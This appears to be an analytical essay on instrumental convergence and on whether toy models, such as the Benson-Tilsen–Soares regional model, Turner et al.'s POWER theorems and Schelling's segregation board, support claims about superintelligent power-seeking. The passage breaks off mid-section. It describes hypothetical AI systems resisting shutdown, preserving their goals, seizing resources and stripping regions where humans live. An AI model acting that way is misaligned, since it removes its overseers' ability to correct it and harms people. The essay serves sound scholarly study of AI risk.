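# Are toy models of power-seeking agents good models of the decisions a superintelligence would face?

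## What claim about superintelligence are the toy models meant to support?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so capable agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same means. The thesis matters in the debate over artificial intelligence because, if true, it would help us predict the behavior of systems that nobody has built and whose goals nobody knows. The prediction is that such a system, whatever its goals, will probably achieve them better by staying in operation and gathering money, computers and influence, and may therefore try to stop people from switching it off. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this is one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, while others think the prediction still lacks adequate support.

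Some arguments that a superintelligence would seek power rely on toy models. A toy model is a deliberately simple formal model that leaves out most features of its target, which here is the decisions of a superintelligent agent. Before asking whether we can learn about those decisions from such a model, it helps to settle which claim the model should support, because writers have made claims of very different strength under the same name.

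### Goals, utilities and decisions

In this literature, an agent chooses acts in pursuit of goals, using some picture of how the world works. It pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help with the final ones. Saying that an AI system "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it pursues goals in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that the worry does not depend on AI systems being conscious or having humanlike beliefs and desires.

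A decision problem consists of the acts open to an agent, the possible outcomes of each act, and the probabilities of those outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

Suppose that an AI system's only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi, and that its utility is the number of decimals, in millions, it has produced by the end of the year. If it keeps working on its current computer, it will certainly reach 100. It could instead stop and try to acquire a second computer. If it succeeded, it would reach 180, but if it failed, the alarmed operators would end the run and leave it with 0. If the chance of success is 60 per cent, the expected utility of trying is 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 0 = 108, which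 is more than 100, so an agent that maximizes expected utility tries. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected utility of trying is only 90, so the agent keeps calculating, even though a second computer would be just as useful to it.

Most real agents face a series of such choices. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state it might be in, and in many of the models the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility.

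The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that far outdoes humans in virtually every domain of interest, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) repeats his definition. Bostrom's earlier paper on the motives of such agents, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom or decency.

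### From any goal to the same means

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence, in this sense, could be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent agent could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system could not have very complicated motives, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds that the thesis is about what is logically possible, which doesn't imply that engineers would find every combination easy to build.

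According to Bales and colleagues, the philosophers Müller and Cannon object that a machine would be dangerous only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals and revise them, and that such a machine would be drawn towards ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. This reply seems enough to defend the thesis as a claim about possibility. But it doesn't establish which goals AI systems are likely to have, and a system that people train for a task may well be more likely to have the goal of completing that task than an arbitrary goal.

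Bostrom thinks we can predict something about what a superintelligence would do even if its goals could be almost anything. His instrumental convergence thesis says that attaining certain things would raise the chance that an agent realizes its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which implies that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The prediction concerns broad classes of behaviour. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) compares it to playing against a much stronger chess program, where you cannot foresee the program's next move but can foresee with confidence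 how the game will end.

Bostrom names five convergent means, and the calculator of pi can illustrate them all:

- Self-preservation: if the system is still running next year, it can produce more decimals then.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present final goals: a successor that cares about chess will not calculate pi.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning finds better methods.
- Technological perfection: better machines turn the same electricity into more digits.
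- Resource acquisition: more matter and energy make more machines.

Critics have disputed individual items on the list. Salib, whom Bales and colleagues cite, argues that an AI system might see self-improvement as a risk to avoid if it could not control the goals of its improved successors. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

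Bostrom hedges more than popular versions of his argument suggest. He notes that more intelligence is not always useful. An agent with access to good advice may have little use for more of its own, and the larva of the sea squirt digests part of its brain once it has fixed itself to a rock. New technology is worth pursuing only if its benefits exceed the resources needed to develop it and learn to use it. An agent that arrives after rivals have secured the available resources may have nothing left to expand into. And if a superintelligence cannot rule out that others like it exist, he says, strategic considerations complicate the argument in ways that nobody yet fully understands. A model that leaves out other agents, or the resources that new technology requires, therefore omits factors that Bostrom thought could matter.

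### Useful, pursued, pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom's formulation contains an inference. It begins with what would help an agent and ends with what agents are likely to do. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both separate the two, and Thorstad adds a stronger claim that he thinks the case for catastrophe needs. In plain words, the claims are these:

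1. Usefulness: having power would help an agent with most of the final goals it might have.
2. Pursuit: most capable agents will try to get power.
3. Catastrophic pursuit: they will try to get so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The claim that power is useful is the easiest to accept, but some definitions make it trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and at no cost, then power is useful by definition, and Gallow remarks that cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. If power instead means having more options, the claim can be false, because more options take longer to consider and other people may resent whoever has them. In the formal models, power is roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. This differs from power over humans, since an agent can gain it by learning mathematics, without anyone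 else losing anything. The philosophy behind the claim is also unfinished. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments like Bostrom's first need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow says that a billion dollars might well help him achieve his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it, and he would probably fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what trying would take, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be and what else one could be doing. The calculator of pi is in the same position when its chance of getting the second computer falls to 50 per cent.

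In Carlsmith's counterpart to this example, most people would be foolish to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. He thinks humans seem modest in their ambitions because their abilities are close to those of their peers, laws and ethical scruples restrain them, and power is usually hard to get. If power were easy to get, most of them would seek it. It is natural to add that a superintelligence would find nearly everything easy to get.

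Gallow rejects that reply. A cost is something the agent does not want, so assuming that costs will be low for a superintelligence means assuming something about its desires, which we should not do a priori if we accept the orthogonality thesis. He is right about what a cost is, but the chance of success depends on ability as well as desire, and greater intelligence ought to raise it. Raising the calculator's chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent changed its choice, even though its goal stayed the same. So more capable agents may pursue power more often without wanting anything different. How much more often depends on what they stand to lose, and we can infer little about that from their intelligence.

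The claim of catastrophic pursuit needs still more support. Thorstad agrees that money is useful for many of his goals but says he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Unlike the billionaire's career, the robbery would bring him money quickly and without risk, but he holds back because he will not sacrifice all his other goals to one. Anyone arguing for catastrophe must therefore show that AI systems would care so little about people that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power. A defender of the argument can reply that human scruples are poor evidence about minds that need not share them. That is fair, but it is an argument about which goals AI systems will have, and it does not follow from the usefulness of power alone.

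### The claims at work in an argument for catastrophe

The best-known step-by-step version of the argument is Carlsmith's, which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He considers whether all of the following will come true by 2070, and he gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer real power (science, strategy, hacking, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
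2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
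6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which is to say that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all the premises of his argument are true at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that power helps achieve nearly any objective. If so, systems with faulty objectives will seek power, and it is hard to build systems that won't, because few useful objectives would give them no reason to. Carlsmith illustrates what the thesis adds with an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms it supplies only one. This fault is harmful, but people can correct it. The danger begins if the system also breaks into other computers to improve its planning, or resists when the operators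 try to take the grid away from it. Carlsmith treats the link between faulty objectives and power-seeking as an empirical hypothesis that could be false, for instance if training produces systems that never consider seeking power. He also lists this part of the argument among those where its abstractions are most likely to mislead.

Thorstad thinks the argument requires catastrophic pursuit, since otherwise steps 5 and 6 have no foundation. That requirement may be slightly too strong. Carlsmith speaks of *some* deployed systems at step 4 and of an aggregate effect at step 5, so many systems might each take a moderate amount of power and the total could still be disastrous, even if most capable agents weren't disposed to pursue power to a catastrophic degree. But someone would have to show how the moderate amounts add up. On either reading, it is not nearly enough to show that power is useful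 to agents, or that they have a weak tendency to pursue it.

### Why people turned to formal models

The informal argument gives no way to measure the tendency. Bostrom's thesis is that pursuit is "likely" for "a wide range" of goals and situations, but it doesn't specify how many goals that is, how to count them, or which situations are included. "Likely" could mean nine agents in ten or only somewhat more often than chance, so two people can accept his wording and disagree completely about the danger.

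Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who were among the first to build a formal model of the thesis, observe that the arguments had until then been "purely philosophical", and that some readers found them obvious and others preposterous. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search. Other writers expected intelligent systems to become ethical because they would benefit from cooperation and trade, or thought resources were so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares hoped to use a model to find the assumptions under which an agent trades, leaves part of the universe untouched or takes what it can. Thorstad gives a less flattering account, in which theorists turned to theorems because the informal arguments had failed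 to persuade.

A formal model removes the vagueness by specifying the states, the acts and the possible utility functions, so that "most goals" can be counted and a tendency can be stated as a probability. The best-known theorems, published in 2021 by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues, have this form, as do the results from which Gallow concludes that the tendency is weaker than Bostrom supposed. But these results are precise only about the model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their mathematics supports Omohundro and Bostrom "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality", and they acknowledge that their agent acts on separate regions of the universe independently, while real physics has no such boundaries.

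In an example that Thorstad takes from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down permanently. Its world has eight states, it knows where every move leads, and there are no other agents. But a superintelligence would act in a world whose states no one can list and whose rules it would only partly know, and governments, companies and other AI systems would respond to what it did.

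## When does a simplified model tell us something about the real thing?

A model can leave out nearly everything and still be a good guide. To find the Earth's orbit, a physicist can apply Newton's laws as if only the Sun and the Earth existed. The result is an ellipse very close to the Earth's actual path. We know the simplification does little harm because Newton's laws also let us calculate the pull of the Moon and the other planets, which changes the orbit only slightly.

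*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) uses this example to separate two kinds of toy model. An embedded toy model applies a confirmed general theory, as the model of the Sun and one planet applies Newton's. The theory then shows how to put back what the modeller left out. An autonomous toy model has no such theory, so anyone who trusts it needs some other reason to think that the omissions don't matter. The best-known autonomous model the paper discusses is the economist Thomas Schelling's, from *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971).

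### Schelling's checkerboard

Schelling wanted to know how far a city could divide by colour through households' separate choices, without anyone organizing it. He took a board of 13 rows and 16 columns and placed 138 counters of two colours on it at random, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each counter stands for a household, and its neighbours are the counters on the eight surrounding squares. A household is content if at least half of its neighbours share its colour. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content. Schelling moved the discontented households one at a time, including any that became discontented along the way, until no household wanted to move.

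At the start, 43 households were discontented, and on average about half of a household's neighbours shared its colour. By the end, the average share had risen to four-fifths or a little more, and the number of households with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling began from the same position but moved the counters in a different order, the households ended up even more divided, and two-thirds had no neighbour of the other colour.

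No household needed this outcome to be content. A regular pattern of alternating colours would have satisfied all of them, but households that move one at a time don't reach it. When a household leaves an area where its colour is scarce, some neighbours of the same colour may find that fewer than half of their remaining neighbours are like them, and they leave too. The household's arrival elsewhere may do the same to neighbours of the other colour. One move can therefore set off others, even by households that were content at the start.

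### Possibility, mechanism, tendency, size

Whether the board is a good model of a city depends on what we use it for. The least demanding use is to show that something is possible. The board shows that households can end up sharply divided without wanting to live apart, and this one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that residents of a divided city must want to. For this purpose, the board only needs households with wishes and habits that real people could have, and it doesn't have to resemble Chicago.

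It takes more to isolate a mechanism at work in real cities. Households there must care about the colour of their neighbours, and some must move because of it. To predict a tendency, such as a city becoming more divided as its residents demand more neighbours like themselves, we also need reason to think the omitted factors won't cancel the effect. To estimate the size of the effect, we would have to get nearly everything important right, including how strong people's preferences are and how easily they can move.

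Schelling warned that his quantities referred only to "an artificial checkerboard" and were unlikely to have any counterpart in the living world. But he thought comparisons between boards, such as the effect of making the minority smaller, might carry over to some extent.

Later accounts of one number in the model support him. Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2012), in *Segregation That No One Seeks*, report that Schelling's agents wanted only 30 per cent of their neighbours to be like themselves and ended up heavily segregated, and Reutlinger and colleagues also give a figure of about 30 per cent. But the striking results in Schelling's 1971 paper come from a demand for one-half. When he lowered the demand to about one-third, the segregation was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, compared with more than four at one-half. Rounding may explain part of the discrepancy,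 since a household with eight neighbours needs three like itself under a 30 per cent rule but only two in Schelling's "one-third" version. Segregation rises steeply between about 35 and 50 per cent, so such small differences can matter a great deal. It would be a mistake to use the model to estimate how strongly people in a real city can prefer neighbours like themselves before the city segregates.

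Reutlinger and colleagues describe the stronger and weaker uses of a model as two kinds of explanation. A how-actually explanation cites the factors that produced something and must be at least approximately true, while a how-possibly explanation cites factors that could have produced it. They think the segregation model explains only how segregation is possible, because neither the model nor the available evidence shows that the factors it cites actually caused segregation.

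Others have taken stronger positions on both sides. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing at all to do with how racial segregation came about in America. *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* is more favourable. It says that simulations with fairly simple preferences can reproduce complex patterns found in real cities, and that surveys confirm that people's preferences about their neighbours play a role. The surveys are relevant because they check whether an ingredient of the model exists in real life. They don't show how much of any particular city's segregation came from people freely acting on those preferences, and how much came from landlords, lenders and laws that kept some of them out. Schelling left out organized discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, but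 he did not claim that either was less powerful than the process he studied.

### Three ways to mean a false assumption

Economists have argued for decades about how much false assumptions matter. Milton Friedman gave the most famous defence of them, writing that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replies that Friedman had conflated three kinds of assumption. Schelling's model assumes that money has no influence on where people live, since any household can move to any empty square on the board. This one assumption can illustrate all three kinds.

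We could mean that incomes differ but that the differences have almost no effect on segregation. Musgrave calls this a negligibility assumption. Evidence could refute it, and Schelling rejected it because colour is correlated with income, and income with residence, so black and white people would not be randomly distributed even if everyone ignored colour when choosing a home.

We could instead make a domain assumption, meaning that the model applies only where money does not restrict people's choices. This might be true of people choosing stools along a lunch counter, where every stool costs the same. The model could then be quite accurate about the counter, but we would not be justified in applying it to a city with expensive and cheap districts.

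Or we could leave income out for now because the model is easier to understand without it, intending to add it later. This is a heuristic assumption, and until somebody adds income, we don't know how much of the result will hold. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a case where somebody did add a missing factor. In a simple model of income distribution, randomly chosen pairs of people repeatedly pool all their money and divide it at random. A later version lets people save some of their money, and it fits income data better.

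The same words can express any of the three assumptions, so it is easy to switch between them. Someone might say that leaving out incomes makes a negligible difference, respond to contrary evidence by saying that the model only covers places without income differences, and then apply it to Chicago, where incomes differ. Each kind of assumption needs a different defence, so we need to know which one a modeller is making before we can hold them to it.

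Philosophers have also tried to interpret idealizations, which are assumptions known to be false of the target, as true claims about it, and their proposals roughly match Musgrave's kinds of assumption. Some read an idealization as the claim that the omitted factor is irrelevant. Others read it as a claim about how the target would behave if the factor were absent. Still others treat the idealized model as approximately true and rely on a background theory to remove the idealizations one by one. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that none of these readings straightforwardly shows that the segregation model explains actual segregation. We can't simply assume that social and economic factors are irrelevant to segregation. If they are present and matter, we have no general law for how they combine with people's preferences and no theory to guide the corrections. Reutlinger and colleagues don't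 claim that every autonomous model has this problem, and they accept that researchers can improve such models by fitting them to data.

More realistic models can be harder to understand, however. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, whose ages, backgrounds and histories he took from demographic records. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp a model this large the way anyone can grasp Schelling's. So a more detailed model doesn't always solve the problem, at least if we want the model to help us understand something.

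### Does the result survive other assumptions?

If we can't remove all the false assumptions from a model, we can change them and see what happens to the result. This method is known as robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins made the case for it in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), where he proposed studying several models of the same thing, each simplified in a different way. If they all lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

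The philosopher Michael Weisberg has since made the procedure more explicit. We first collect models that share a result, then look for the common structure that produces it. We can then conclude that if a real system has that structure, and nothing else interferes, the result will follow. We must still find out whether the real system has that structure.

Schelling began this work himself. He lined up 70 people in a row instead of scattering them over a board, and each wanted at least half of his eight nearest neighbours, four on each side, to be of his own colour. They sorted themselves into six clusters of about 12 people, and about 81 per cent of people's neighbours were then of their own colour. Different random starting positions gave similar clusters. But on the board, larger neighbourhoods weakened segregation, at least when people's demands were moderate and the two colours were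 roughly equal in number.

Later researchers changed the preferences, the rules for moving and the shape of the space. Muldoon and colleagues report that segregation appeared in every such variation they knew of. They then tried a much harsher test, placing 498 agents of three types on a 35-by-35 grid and making each agent content only if its own type was a minority, at most about a third, of the agents it could see. Discontented agents moved in a random direction until they found an empty square.

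Even these agents usually ended up segregated, though the outcome depended on how far they could see. Agents with a short range of vision formed only tiny clusters that did not last. Larger ranges produced larger clusters, but the clusters disappeared when everyone could see the whole grid. Muldoon and colleagues conclude that partial information causes the segregation, because agents of the same type tend to share the same information and react to it in the same way.

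This finding makes segregation look more robust but Schelling's explanation of it less secure. If people end up segregated whether they seek out or avoid their own kind, a segregated city is poor evidence for either motive. A result can survive a change of assumptions because a different mechanism now produces it. Anyone who uses robustness to support a mechanism therefore has to check that the same mechanism is at work in each model, not just count the models that agree.

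The result also has limits. *The Schelling model of segregation*, a teaching version of the model, demonstrates that changing the rule for when a household accepts a new home can change the outcome dramatically. The sociologists van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy had argued that a stronger preference for integration can lead to more segregation, provided that people respond to their surroundings gradually instead of at a sharp threshold. *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, a reply to them, traces this paradox to how they specified people's responses and finds that it occurs only under a narrow set of assumptions. It also finds that the preferences for integration that black respondents expressed in a survey are compatible with very low segregation. So it matters which variations people try, because even a hundred versions would make the result look more robust than it is if they all left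 out the preferences that challenge it.

### Agreement among false models

Orzack and Sober (1993) make the standard objection to robustness analysis in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. If we knew that one of our models was true, whatever all of them implied would also be true. But if every model is false, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence about the world, since they may agree because they share a false assumption. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) also reports their complaint that nobody had properly defined robustness.

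For example, suppose researchers build a thousand models of segregation, varying the households' preferences and the shape of the board, but let every household move into any empty home in all of them. The models' agreement would not be evidence about a city where households can't do this, because the models would all share that false assumption, even though they differ in others.

The objection seems right about what counts as evidence about the world. Muldoon and colleagues acknowledge that most people who study the robustness of Schelling's result have not asked whether its assumptions are accurate. *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* distinguishes whether the predictions of such models fit what we know about cities from whether they survive different assumptions about individual behaviour.

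But Levins may have claimed less for robustness analysis than his critics supposed. According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, he did not offer it as a guarantee of truth, and regarded truth as always provisional. Weisberg's version is also compatible with most of the objection, since it uses agreement between models to learn what follows from a structure and relies on observation to establish that the structure exists. On this view, robustness analysis helps us find out which part of a model we need to check against the world.

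### From an imaginary city to a real one

The economist Robert Sugden has a different account of how a model can teach us about the world. In *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (2009), he argues that a model like Schelling's describes an imaginary world that could have been real. If we find a pattern in several real cities, we might expect to find it in another. Sugden thinks we can reason in much the same way from imaginary cities to real ones, and that we can be more confident when the imaginary cities are more credible.

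A credible model needs a consistent story, and its assumptions must also fit what we know about causal processes in the real world, as Sugden says in a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*. Schelling's assumptions about households fit reasonably well, because some people do mind being in a minority and some do move away.

The difficult step is going from the model's world to the real one. The philosopher Hoyningen-Huene notes in *Sugden on Economic Models* that this step rests on a "significant similarity" between the two. But the checkerboard resembles a city only in some respects, so we need to know which similarities matter for the conclusion. A story can mislead us through what it omits even if everything it includes is credible. Credibility therefore seems to be about the right standard for claiming that something is possible, but too weak for predicting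 that it will happen.

Cartwright (2009), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, thinks critics are unfair to economists when they object to unrealistic assumptions as such. Galileo rolled balls down very smooth planes because removing friction let him see what gravity does by itself, and many unrealistic assumptions in economics serve the same purpose. She worries about the others. Economists have few general principles from which to derive results, so they add extra structure, such as a particular form for people's preferences, until something follows. The result may then come from this structure and not from the cause they wanted to study, and a credible story can hide this. Mathematical rigour doesn't prevent the problem, since a proof only guarantees that the conclusion follows from all the assumptions together.

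Schelling's checkerboard contains assumptions of both sorts. Leaving out income removes a disturbing cause, much as Galileo removed friction. Giving everyone eight neighbouring squares and leaving a third of the board empty removes nothing. The game couldn't be played without some choice of neighbourhood size and number of empty squares, but these choices can also affect the result. In one variation, people wanted three neighbours like themselves among the eight surrounding squares and were indifferent to everyone else. They ended up about as segregated as people who wanted half their neighbours to be like themselves. Because of the empty squares, the average person began with only about five and a half neighbours, so three were already a majority. On a full board, three would have been well under half. The number of empty squares therefore partly determines how demanding people are.

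### Four questions to put to a model

These arguments suggest four questions for anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from a toy model:

1. What job is the model doing? The standard of evidence depends on whether someone is using it to establish a possibility, isolate a mechanism, predict a tendency or estimate a size. A model that does one of these jobs well may be useless for the next.
2. Which assumptions carry the result? They may not be the ones that the modeller emphasizes. Schelling found that the order in which people moved made little difference to his row of 70, unless he allowed them to anticipate the outcome and try to make the groups as large or as small as possible. So their lack of foresight may matter more than the order of their moves.
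3. Does the result survive changing those assumptions? The changes should include assumptions that every existing version of the model shares, and the mechanism should survive along with the result.
4. Is the target inside the model's domain? Schelling's analysis requires two groups, such that everyone belongs to exactly one of them and everyone can tell which. A city where many people belong to both groups or to neither fails that condition, however well the model works elsewhere.

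## What do the best-known power-seeking theorems prove?

Two formal models of instrumental convergence have attracted most of the discussion. In one, an agent moves resources between the regions of a universe, and the theorems concern when it takes resources from a region it cares little about. In the other, an agent moves between the states of a small world, and the theorems concern which moves are best for most of the goals it might have. Each model contains something important that the other lacks, though people often cite them together.

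### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built the regional model, the older of the two. *New paper* (2015), an announcement of the work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose executive director co-wrote it, describes the work's subject as strategies that tend to be useful for most possible ends. The model's universe has a finite number of regions, each in one of finitely many states. The agent has a pool of resources, which can be energy, matter or a technology. At every step it divides the pool among the regions and chooses an act in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which acts it can choose there. The act and the region's present state then determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back. The agent can always do nothing, which uses no resources.

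The agent has a separate utility for each region and adds them up. Only the final states count:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Out of all the strategies its resources permit, the agent follows one that makes U as high as possible.

Regions affect one another only through the resources they use and produce. The agent can therefore be indifferent to a region, meaning its utility for that region is the same whatever happens there, and still have a use for the region's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something more. They have in mind things like solar panels, which eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

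They prove three theorems:

1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region and could get a cheap lunch there using only resources that one of its best strategies leaves idle. Then at least one of its best strategies extracts resources from the region.
2. Suppose also that those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then all of its best strategies extract resources from the region.
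3. The same holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as it cares little enough. If u is the best it can do elsewhere without the extra resources, v is what it can do elsewhere with them, and Δ is the difference between its utilities for the best and worst states of the region, then all of its best strategies extract resources whenever v > u + Δ.

The proofs are short. If a strategy leaves the region alone, the agent can add the cheap lunch and use the resources it gains elsewhere. The agent then loses at most Δ in the region and gains more than Δ outside it, so the original strategy wasn't the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

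### When does the agent strip a region?

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates its theorems with a "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered and useless. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

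Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. The agent's workshop starts as 0000, and the region where humans live starts as 1111. The agent starts with no energy, gets 1 unit of utility for each 1 in its workshop, and is indifferent to the human region. If it leaves the humans alone, the best it can do is burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns the humans' four bits, it can flip all four of its own for a utility of 4, so it burns them.

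Now suppose the agent gives each 1 in the human region a weight of w. Leaving the humans alone is worth 2 + 4w, while stripping their region is still worth 4. The agent strips the region if w is less than one half and leaves it alone if w is more. The third theorem implies the same result, with v = 4, u = 2 and Δ = 4w.

But an agent can care about a region without wanting what its inhabitants want. In the example, the humans are safe at a high w because their region already looks exactly as the agent wants. If they preferred 1010, the agent would not respect that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent leaves at most one 0 in any region it cares about, because it can always burn one spare 0 to flip another. They conclude that the agent never leaves the human region alone, whatever its values. That is slightly too strong, as the case of 1111 shows, but the exception is not very comforting.

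Several assumptions produce the result:

- The agent has a large enough use for more energy. The second theorem only implies that it extracts *something*. To show that it burns all the bits in a region, or all but one, Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as there are bits in the region. If the workshop had started as 1110, one burned bit would have been enough, and the agent would have had no reason to burn the other three.
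- Nobody in the region can surprise the agent. The region's next state depends only on its present state, the agent's act and the resources behind it, so any people there are part of a mechanism that the agent already understands.
- Delay costs nothing, because only the final state counts.
- The agent finds the best strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say is tantamount to assuming that it is more or less omniscient.

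They present the perfect optimizer as an assumption to replace in later work, which makes it a heuristic assumption in Musgrave's sense. They also want a model in which the agent is part of its environment. In their current model, the agent stands outside the universe, so its survival and intelligence can be represented only awkwardly. For example, one could add a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states, and call that death.

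"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" applies its model to the real world and puts the burden of proof on people who think a superintelligence would ignore us. A superintelligence with no preferences about what happens to humans would leave the biosphere alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. The paper calls this implausible, since a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average another hundred million in plants and other living matter. Space contains far more energy, but an agent with a use for both would take both. The model also allows for trade, but the agent trades with humans only as long as trading gets it more than force would.

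Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that an agent that doesn't care about humanity will treat it badly, but finds this unremarkable. He compares it to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he cares little for and grinds up every morning. He also points out that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could give the human region a high weight so that resources flow into it. The example of 1010 shows why this may not be enough, since the designers would also have to give the agent the right preferences about the region. Still, Thorstad is right that the model gives us no reason to expect the wrong preferences. Its theorems derive what the agent does from how much it cares. They don't establish how many possible ends would lead an agent to behave this way, so they can't support claims about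 "most possible ends".

### Measuring power by what an agent could achieve

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does count ends. The final version appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and most later power-seeking theorems build on it.

Their model is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and acts. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the act. A reward function R assigns each state a number and represents the agent's goal. The agent collects the reward of each state it visits but discounts later rewards, so a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The closer γ is to 1, the more far-sighted the agent is. V*(s) is the highest expected total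 of discounted rewards that the agent can achieve from state s.

If V*(s) is high for many different reward functions, then s is a good place from which to pursue many different goals. This is the idea behind the measure that Turner and colleagues call POWER, in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E stands for the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward it gets there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into something like a reward per step. An agent that gets the reward r at every future step collects a discounted total of γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying this by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. Without the factor, the result would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

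Suppose the agent can move from s to any of k end states, where it stays forever, and the reward of every state is an independent random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent picks the end state with the highest reward, so the POWER of s is the average of the highest of k such numbers. The chance that all k are below x is xᵏ, so the average of the highest is k/(k + 1). An agent that has shut down can only stay where it is, so k is 1 and its POWER is 1/2. With two options POWER is 2/3, and with nine it is 0.9.

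Increasing the number of options from 9 to 99 would raise this measure of power only from 0.9 to 0.99. An agent with eleven times as many options would therefore do only about a tenth better on average.

One problem with measuring power by counting the states an agent can reach is that we have to choose how many steps ahead to look. An older measure, called empowerment, does roughly this count in simple worlds. Turner and colleagues give an example where its value never settles as we look further ahead, because it depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

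A state's POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If we were certain that the agent wanted only to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER. So to call one state more powerful than another in general, we need a way to make claims about most goals at once.

### What "most reward functions" means

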